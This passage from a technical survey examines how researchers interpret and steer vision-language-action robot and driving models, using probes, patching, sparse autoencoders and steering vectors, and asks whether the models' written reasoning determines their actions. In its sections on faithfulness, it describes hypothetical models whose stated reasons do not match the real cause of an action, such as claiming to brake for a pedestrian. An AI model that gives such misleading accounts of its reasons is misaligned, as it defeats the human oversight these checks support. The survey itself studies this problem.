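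π0.5 did not follow the meaning of a negative instruction. Told not to do a task, it did it in 96.7% of 30 attempts. The models' activations nevertheless contained a great deal of information about the instruction. Linear probes could tell the types of instruction apart with over 99% accuracy, even where changing the instruction hardly changed the behaviour.

*Encoded but Not in Control*, by Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), reports the same gap for individual objects. They kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object that the arm could see and reach. In simulation, π0.5 went for the requested object in 13.0% of attempts and for the scene's usual target in 86.5%. On a real robot, the figures were 10.8% and 80.8%. GR00T N1.7 almost never switched. Linear probes could still recover the requested object from the activations with high accuracy.

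Zhang and colleagues made a similar change but describe π0.5's behaviour differently. In their tests, the model usually went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. Both descriptions could fit the same movement if the scene's usual target now stands there. Otherwise, the difference must come from the choice of scenes and objects or from the fine-tuned versions of the model.

To test whether the models use such information, Grant and colleagues also replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added one vector, computed from runs with the real instruction, to an early layer of π0.5's vision-language model. The robot then completed the intended task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random vector and 139 with the real instruction. Similar edits worked on X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T but not on OpenVLA-OFT.

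This is better evidence about goals than the injection experiment because every later layer still used information from the live scene. But its scope is narrow, because the vector came from the same scene and the team did not test whether it could override a competing instruction.

### Where language enters the action expert

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, October 2026) examined smaller changes in wording. The researchers took 10,000 moments from recordings of ten long LIBERO tasks and gave π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 instructions altered in five ways: a synonym, a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), a reversed direction ("right" for "left"), an object absent from the scene, or no words at all. They then estimated how much each layer of the action generator contributed to the resulting change in the action.

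Exact activation patching needs a separate run for every layer and position, so they mostly used a cheaper approximation called attribution patching:

effect ≈ (h_original − h_altered) · ∇M

Here h_original and h_altered are a layer's activations under the two instructions, M is the error of the predicted action, and the gradient ∇M is the rate at which M changes with the activations. The formula assumes that this rate stays constant between h_original and h_altered.

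The approximation worked for GR00T, where its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with exact patching on a selection of layers, but for π0.5 the correlation was only 0.09. With reversed directions, the approximation also got the sign of π0.5's effect wrong. The full layer-by-layer map is therefore trustworthy only for GR00T, and the findings for π0.5 depend on the layers that Wulff and Cangelosi checked with exact patching.

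Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. GR00T's action generator receives text from the vision-language model only at every fourth layer, and the largest changes in its activations had the same spacing. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link between the architecture and this pattern as a hypothesis because the two models differ in many other ways.

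A large effect can mean either that the model understood the new wording or that it became confused, because Wulff and Cangelosi scored every prediction against the original demonstration. If "left" becomes "right" and the model correctly turns right, its error still rises. They point out that their method finds where language influences the action but cannot show whether the model interpreted the language correctly. Testing that would require letting the robot act on the altered instructions.

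### Sparse autoencoders that reconstruct well and fail

Probes and patching need a researcher to choose what to look for. Sparse autoencoders can suggest candidates.

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on the five models and found features for 79 concepts, including actions and objects. To check whether an autoencoder kept the information a policy needs, they replaced the original activations with its reconstruction and ran the robot. They either reconstructed each action position separately, or averaged the activations over all action positions, reconstructed the average and copied it back to each position.

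| Success rate | Original activations | Separate positions | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |

Averaging π0.5's activations across positions ruined the policy. The autoencoder reconstructed more than 95% of the variance in its training target, but that target was already an average. Suppose an activation is 1 at the first position, 2 at the second and 3 at the third. An autoencoder can reconstruct the average of 2 perfectly, but writing 2 at all three positions erases the order of the movement. π0.5 depends on such differences to separate approaching an object from handling it and finishing the task.

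Averaging affected the other models to different degrees, and part of the damage came from how the team inserted the result. When they kept the original activations and added only the autoencoder's edit, the success rate with averaging rose from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA. The team ran these tests on single layers and reports no such tests for π0.5.

Replacing activations harmed the original OpenVLA most. Its autoencoders reconstructed 87% to 96% of the variance in its activations, but inserting the reconstruction at any layer except the last reduced success to 0%. Grant and colleagues attribute this to its action tokens. A small error can move a number into another of the 256 bins, and each of the seven tokens in an action depends on the ones before it. OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous numbers, did much better. This fits their explanation, but the two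 models also differ in other ways.

A feature with a clear name may also have little influence. Depending on the model, removing a single feature had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations. Other features may carry the same concept, or the policy may not need it. In one test on π0.5, removing features chosen because they matched a concept left success at 93%, while removing features chosen because they predicted the arm's movement lowered success by 14 percentage points.

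### Steering speed and height

Some researchers skip the search for a full account and try to change one aspect of a robot's behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this with individual neurons in the MLP layers. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

Each neuron i has a fixed vector wᵢ, and its activation fᵢ(x) determines how much of that vector is added to the layer's output. These vectors have the same form as the ones the network uses to predict its next token, so one can list the words that each vector makes more probable. Häon and colleagues picked groups of neurons whose top words concerned speed, height or direction, and held their activations at a chosen value while the robot worked. The method requires no extra training.

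In simulation, activating "fast" neurons in OpenVLA produced movements that were on average 28% larger than activating "slow" neurons did. The size of the effect varied greatly with the settings. The robot could still move with these neurons altered, so at least some kinds of internal intervention are possible with OpenVLA's action tokens.

On a real arm, they used π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations with high and low paths, or fast and slow ones, without labelling the differences. Steering "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering "slow" neurons produced the slowest predicted movements. Steering "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect compared with no intervention, possibly because the model's normal movements were already high and fast. Adding the word to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

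For the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions while the program computed what the steered model would have done. The experiment therefore shows that the steered model predicted slower movements, but not that the robot could finish the job at that speed. Häon and colleagues also warn that one group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron labelled "up" may act differently in another task.

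### Steering without an explanation

The later paper *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) uses activations from successful and failed attempts to steer the model towards states associated with success in general. For comparison, it also tests steering with a sparse autoencoder, combining every feature that passes two filters instead of choosing a few that a person could name.

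Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, collected up to ten successes and ten failures for each task and trained linear classifiers on π0.5's activations to distinguish the two. They used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors. On 15 perturbed LIBERO tasks, this raised the average success rate from 44.4% to 66.2%, while a random vector had no effect. They had selected tasks that the model sometimes completed without steering, so the method makes an unreliable ability more reliable and may not help where the model always fails.

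For each task, Lei and colleagues found by trial whether to push the activations towards or away from what the classifier associated with failure, and how strongly. In 6 of the 15 simulated tasks and in both tests on a real robot, they chose to push towards it, even though a classifier trained on failures should give a direction to avoid. In one of these tasks, success rose from 39.3% to 90.0%. They suggest that the vector represents some quantity that one task needs more of and another needs less of, but they do not identify it.

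The vectors also transferred unevenly. One that helped the robot put a bowl on a plate in a changed scene also helped after objects had moved. Another, from a task in which the robot confused alphabet soup with butter, made performance worse in a task where the robot confused the soup with salad dressing. Someone who understood what the vectors represent could have predicted this, but Lei and colleagues explained it only after seeing the results, by proposing that the failures had different causes.

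Internal measurements can also guide fine-tuning. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) used 20 demonstrations of a task to find the 20 attention heads, out of 144, whose activations best predicted the demonstrated actions. They then fine-tuned only the queries of those heads and the MLPs in the same layers. On a real arm, this worked better than broader fine-tuning on all five tasks for π0 and on four for π0.5. When they trained the queries without the MLPs, success on one task was 10% instead of 80%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the MLPs, which the selection did not examine. The selection also does not show what the model does with the information in those heads.

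Zhang and colleagues instead derived their steering method from an experiment on causes. Having found that the visual route leads to the moved object and the direct route to its old place, they strengthened one and removed the other:

v_new = v + a · v_visual − v_direct

Here v is the direction that π0.5 predicts during flow matching, v_visual and v_direct are the changes in v that the visual and direct routes cause, and a sets how much to strengthen the visual route. The method needs no examples of failure and no outside information about where the object is. On LIBERO's Object suite with moved objects, it raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% and largely preserved its performance on the original tasks. The improvement also supports the paper's account of the two routes, because the prediction behind the formula could have been wrong.

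## Which parts of the architecture make these agents hard to interpret

Bloom traced obstacle avoidance in a one-layer Decision Transformer to individual weights. Studies of π0.5 found ways to alter its behaviour but explained none of its skills in comparable detail. Generalist agents are harder to interpret partly because they are larger, but also because of several design choices, each of which obscures something different.

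### Many tasks in one set of weights

Researchers usually can't explain how a network picks up a cup by finding its "cup" neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may be spread over several layers.

A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. For example, two neurons can hold three features:

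| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cup in gripper | 1 | 0 |
| Drawer open | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Ball near paddle | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the cup feature is present, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the robot is holding a cup and the drawer is open, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for both features are 0.5 instead of 1.

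Neuron 1 has no single meaning here. Setting it to zero erases the cup feature and weakens each of the other two by about a quarter, so ablating it would affect three unrelated behaviours.

Features that rarely occur together can overlap with little interference. A kitchen drawer and the ball in Breakout never appear in the same scene, so a network trained on both can use the same neurons to represent them. Features therefore probably overlap more in a generalist such as Gato than in a network trained on one game. Researchers could test this by training the same architecture on one task and on hundreds, then comparing how much the features overlap.

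Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate overlapping features after training, with the mixed results described in the previous section. Barez and colleagues also survey methods that train a network to be more interpretable, for instance by forcing most of its weights to zero so that each neuron has few connections.

### Tokens without words

Researchers can partly interpret a language model's inner layers by comparing the vectors in them with the model's vocabulary. If "sponge" and "cloth" score highest, the vector probably relates to cleaning. This method helps less with motor commands, because a high score for one of RT-2's action tokens may indicate a movement of 3 mm but not the reason for it.

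Häon and colleagues examined how much verbal meaning a model retains after robot training. They sampled ten neurons from each layer of π0 and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0 was built from, and looked for patterns in the words each neuron favours. Recognisable patterns were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, and training had repurposed fewer than a quarter of π0's neurons for actions.

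However, action tokens appeared among the favoured tokens in every layer, most often in the last. The network seems to have already started on the movement by the time it finishes working out the task, so a researcher can't simply read a finished plan from one layer.

Agents that didn't start from a language model lack even this help. Decision Transformer has no vocabulary for its states, and JAT compresses a whole game screen into one vector. Agents are easier to interpret when their designers give each object its own input, as in MemoryDT and one version of PaLM-E. In a simulator, researchers can also train probes on the exact positions of objects.

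### A goal without a value function

An agent with a value function estimates how many points each action will lead to. If its estimates are 5 for "left" and 3 for "right", an engineer can see that it predicts two more points from going left. Decision Transformer outputs only a probability for each action. A high probability for "left" may mean that going left leads to the requested return, or that the players in the training data usually went left.

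Multi-Game Decision Transformer is somewhat easier to inspect because it predicts which returns are likely from the current position, but it does not predict a separate return for each possible action. Similarly, anyone can read "quality: 5" in π0.7's prompt, but reading it does not reveal how it changes the robot's movement. Generalist has only a hypothesis about how GEN-1.5 uses a demonstration.

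Adding a value function does not necessarily solve this. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, tested a method that uses a value function to choose among π0's proposed actions. The function's estimates tracked the robot's progress well on trained tasks but were too high on new combinations of familiar tasks, where the robot succeeded only about 15% of the time. An engineer relying on those estimates would have thought the task was going well.

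### Movements that start from noise

OpenVLA gives a probability for each of its 256 action bins, so researchers can check whether moving the other way also had a substantial probability. π0.5's action expert turns random numbers into a single movement, so researchers have to run it repeatedly with different random numbers to find the alternatives.

The refinement steps also give researchers more activations to examine. With 18 layers and ten steps, there would be 180 sets for one chunk of actions. Jiang and colleagues developed a method that applies the network's final action readout to the activations at each layer and step, which gives a series of draft movements. They then compare the drafts for two instructions given with the same image.

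Changing the instruction changed these drafts, so the method can help find where language enters the calculation. Jiang and colleagues caution that the drafts are not calibrated predictions of what the robot will do.

Continuous output does seem to tolerate the small errors of a sparse autoencoder better than OpenVLA's action tokens do.

### Actions that change the next input

If an intervention shifts every command by 0.2 mm to the left, the gripper is 1 cm off course after 50 commands, unless the policy corrects the error. The camera images have also changed by then, so later differences in the activations may come from the intervention or from the new images.

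In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a robot model that writes a short text before each group of ten actions. They altered this text in 1,509 simulated episodes, which turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. The overall success rate fell only from 78.9% to 78.3%, but anyone who examined just one episode whose outcome changed could have concluded that altering the text helped a great deal or did serious harm.

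Such effects are easier to study in a simulator because researchers can restart it from a saved state and repeat an episode with and without the intervention. A real robot arm and the objects around it never return to exactly the same state. Chatbots also receive their own earlier output as input, but researchers can save and replay a text conversation exactly.

### Several networks in one robot

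Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system with two models. One plans the task and judges when each step is finished, and the other turns the current instruction into movements. Because the models communicate in words, the developers could classify failures by their source. They compared two planners:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
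|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Movement failed | 13% | 9% |

The same model made the movements in both systems, yet fewer movements failed with the better planner. If this wasn't chance, the planner's choice of instructions also affected how often the movements succeeded. The breakdown of failures helps show where a task went wrong, but the model that failed there may not be the only cause.

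Communicating in words also limits the planner, which can influence the low-level policy only through instructions that the policy was trained to follow (*RoboThink*, 2026). Other systems avoid this limit by passing activations between networks, as π0.7 does between its vision-language model and action expert, but people can't read activations directly.

### Plans, pictures and written thoughts

Some intermediate outputs clearly influence the robot, such as the steps of PaLM-E's plans and the subtasks and goal images in π0.7's prompt. They show what the robot should achieve next, but not why the planner chose that step or how the policy will grip the object.

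The action model in Gemini Robotics 1.5 also generates text about its next steps before it moves. Given the task of packing a suitcase for London, the planner might check the weather and instruct the action model to pack a rain jacket. The action model can then break this down into "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" and small movements such as "move the gripper to the left". In one test, a water bottle slipped from a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left, and the next written step was to pick it up with the left hand.

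The robot's thoughts improved its progress on multi-step tasks. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* also states that these thoughts make the robot much more interpretable because people can read what it plans to do, but the evidence for this is qualitative.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Gemini's thoughts are functional because they improve its progress. They could still be unfaithful, because the network that produces the movement also receives the images and the instruction and can act on those directly.

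Unfaithful text can still be useful. If a robot writes "pick up the knife" and then reliably does so, a person has time to stop it, whatever the real reason for the choice.

### Does the text determine the action?

To test whether a robot model uses its written reasoning, *Fast ECoT* (2025) makes it act after writing only part of that reasoning and compares the action with the one it produces after the full text. If the model ignores what it writes, the two actions should be identical. When the model wrote no reasoning, the difference was notably small, possibly because the model was built from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without writing anything.

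Karnik and colleagues instead replaced DeepThinkVLA's text and ran the same 100 episodes each time:

| Text given to the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Intended action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

The differences are small enough to be chance. Editing the text changed 19% to 27% of the gripper commands, so the text had some effect, but the changes had little to do with its meaning. In a larger set of runs, when the text indicated a grasp or release, the fingers moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement are probably harmless, because the arm may still have been moving toward the object.

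*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger effect in the same model. Naming the wrong object in the instruction lowered the model's success rate from 97.3% to 11.5%. Giving the model the reasoning text it would have written for the correct instruction raised the rate to 59.3%, while the instruction was still wrong.

They used LIBERO's Goal suite, in which the image does not reveal the task. In earlier runs with correct instructions, reasoning text that named the wrong objects lowered success by 19 percentage points on that suite but by only 3 to 6 points on the others. The two studies may therefore be compatible. DeepThinkVLA seems to use the text to identify its target when the scene does not make the target clear, while largely ignoring the parts about opening or closing the gripper. Trinh and colleagues did not test the wrong instruction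 with empty reasoning text, so part of the recovery may come from removing misleading text rather than supplying correct text.

Studies of self-driving models also disagree at first sight. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four models, for example by replacing a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the road was clear. Any new wording might disturb a network, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

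effect of meaning = shift in path after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

If an edit moves the planned path by 0.5 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, only the 0.2 m difference counts as an effect of meaning. These effects were small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras.

Karnik and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with Alpamayo 1.5, one of the same four models. They used a second network to steer the model's text towards accurate statements. The share of statements that an AI judge considered correct rose from 76% to 90%, and the collision rate in 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. They did not change the driving model itself, so the improvement must have come through the text.

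Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect can be small by comparison and still prevent a collision. Manalu and colleagues measured individual predictions, but small changes can also add up over a whole drive.

### Checking that words and actions agree

A simpler check is whether the text matches the action. Foutter and colleagues score five links, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the movement fits the stated reason. They prove that a faithful model would pass every check if the checks were perfect. But an unfaithful model can also pass. For example, it might brake because of the car ahead but write that it is braking for a pedestrian who is also there.

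Compared with training for accurate driving alone, training a model on these scores raised the share of fully consistent outputs on German roads from 43% to 61%, but also increased its path error by about 4%. Foutter and colleagues also argue that faithful reasoning helps in rare situations. They added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model responded properly in both text and movement in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. These counts are too small to support the argument.

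Wu and colleagues make the robot follow its written plan more closely. In their experiments, a version of π0 that writes plans got every plan right on the tasks it was trained on, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan. Their method generates up to ten possible action sequences, simulates the results and uses a vision-language model to look for one that achieves the written step. This makes the plan a better guide to what the robot will do, but it does not explain how the network produced the candidates.

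### What is specific to these agents

Most of these obstacles affect any large network. Sharkey and colleagues describe neurons with several meanings in image models and misleading attention patterns in language models. Even a small Transformer that learned a simple form of addition used a method that researchers understood only in retrospect.

Older reinforcement-learning agents were also opaque, so the Transformer did not create the problem. DQN outputs a value for each joystick move, but the network that computes those values is hard to interpret. Research on concepts spread over many units goes back at least to 1986, according to Barez and colleagues.

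In some ways, robot models are easier to study than chatbots. A simulator gives the exact position of every object, success is often easy to measure, and motor commands have precise physical meanings. The difficulties more specific to robot models are that motor commands have no verbal meaning, the policy can often act without using its written reasoning, and nobody can replay a real robot's situation exactly.

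A classical robot system avoids many of these difficulties because engineers write its main steps as separate, explicit models. For a flat arm with two joints, the gripper's position is

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two segments and θ₁ and θ₂ are the joint angles. With segments of 30 and 20 cm and angles of 90° and −90°, the gripper is at x = 20 and y = 30. If it misses a cup at y = 35, an engineer can check the cup position reported by the vision software, then the planned path, then the joint angles. If the vision software reported y = 30, the cause is clear.

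π0.5 may contain the same information, but researchers need a probe to find it and an intervention to show that the policy uses it. Häon and colleagues consider this lack of insight a central obstacle to using learned policies in the real world. The classical approach has its own limits, since engineers have to model each kind of task in advance, and the vision software is often a neural network too. A hybrid such as ReGuide keeps part of the advantage, because its program stores the target's position explicitly while π0.5 handles the grasp.

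### Which models outsiders can examine

Patching and ablation require access to a model's weights, and companies have kept many of the best-known agents closed:

| Model | Access |
|---|---|
| Gato, RT-2 | Weights not released |
| JAT, OpenVLA | Weights, code and training data public |
| π0, π0.5 | Weights public |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Open-source |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Selected partners only at its launch in September 2025 |

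The Robot Report's *Gemini Robotics 1.5 enables agentic experiences, explains Google DeepMind* (2025) reports that developers could use the planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, through an online service. Such access lets outsiders test a model's answers but not alter its activations.

Agents are also easier to interpret when their training data are public. Researchers who have only the weights of π0.5 can intervene on a feature, but they can't search all of the model's training data for the examples that produced that feature.
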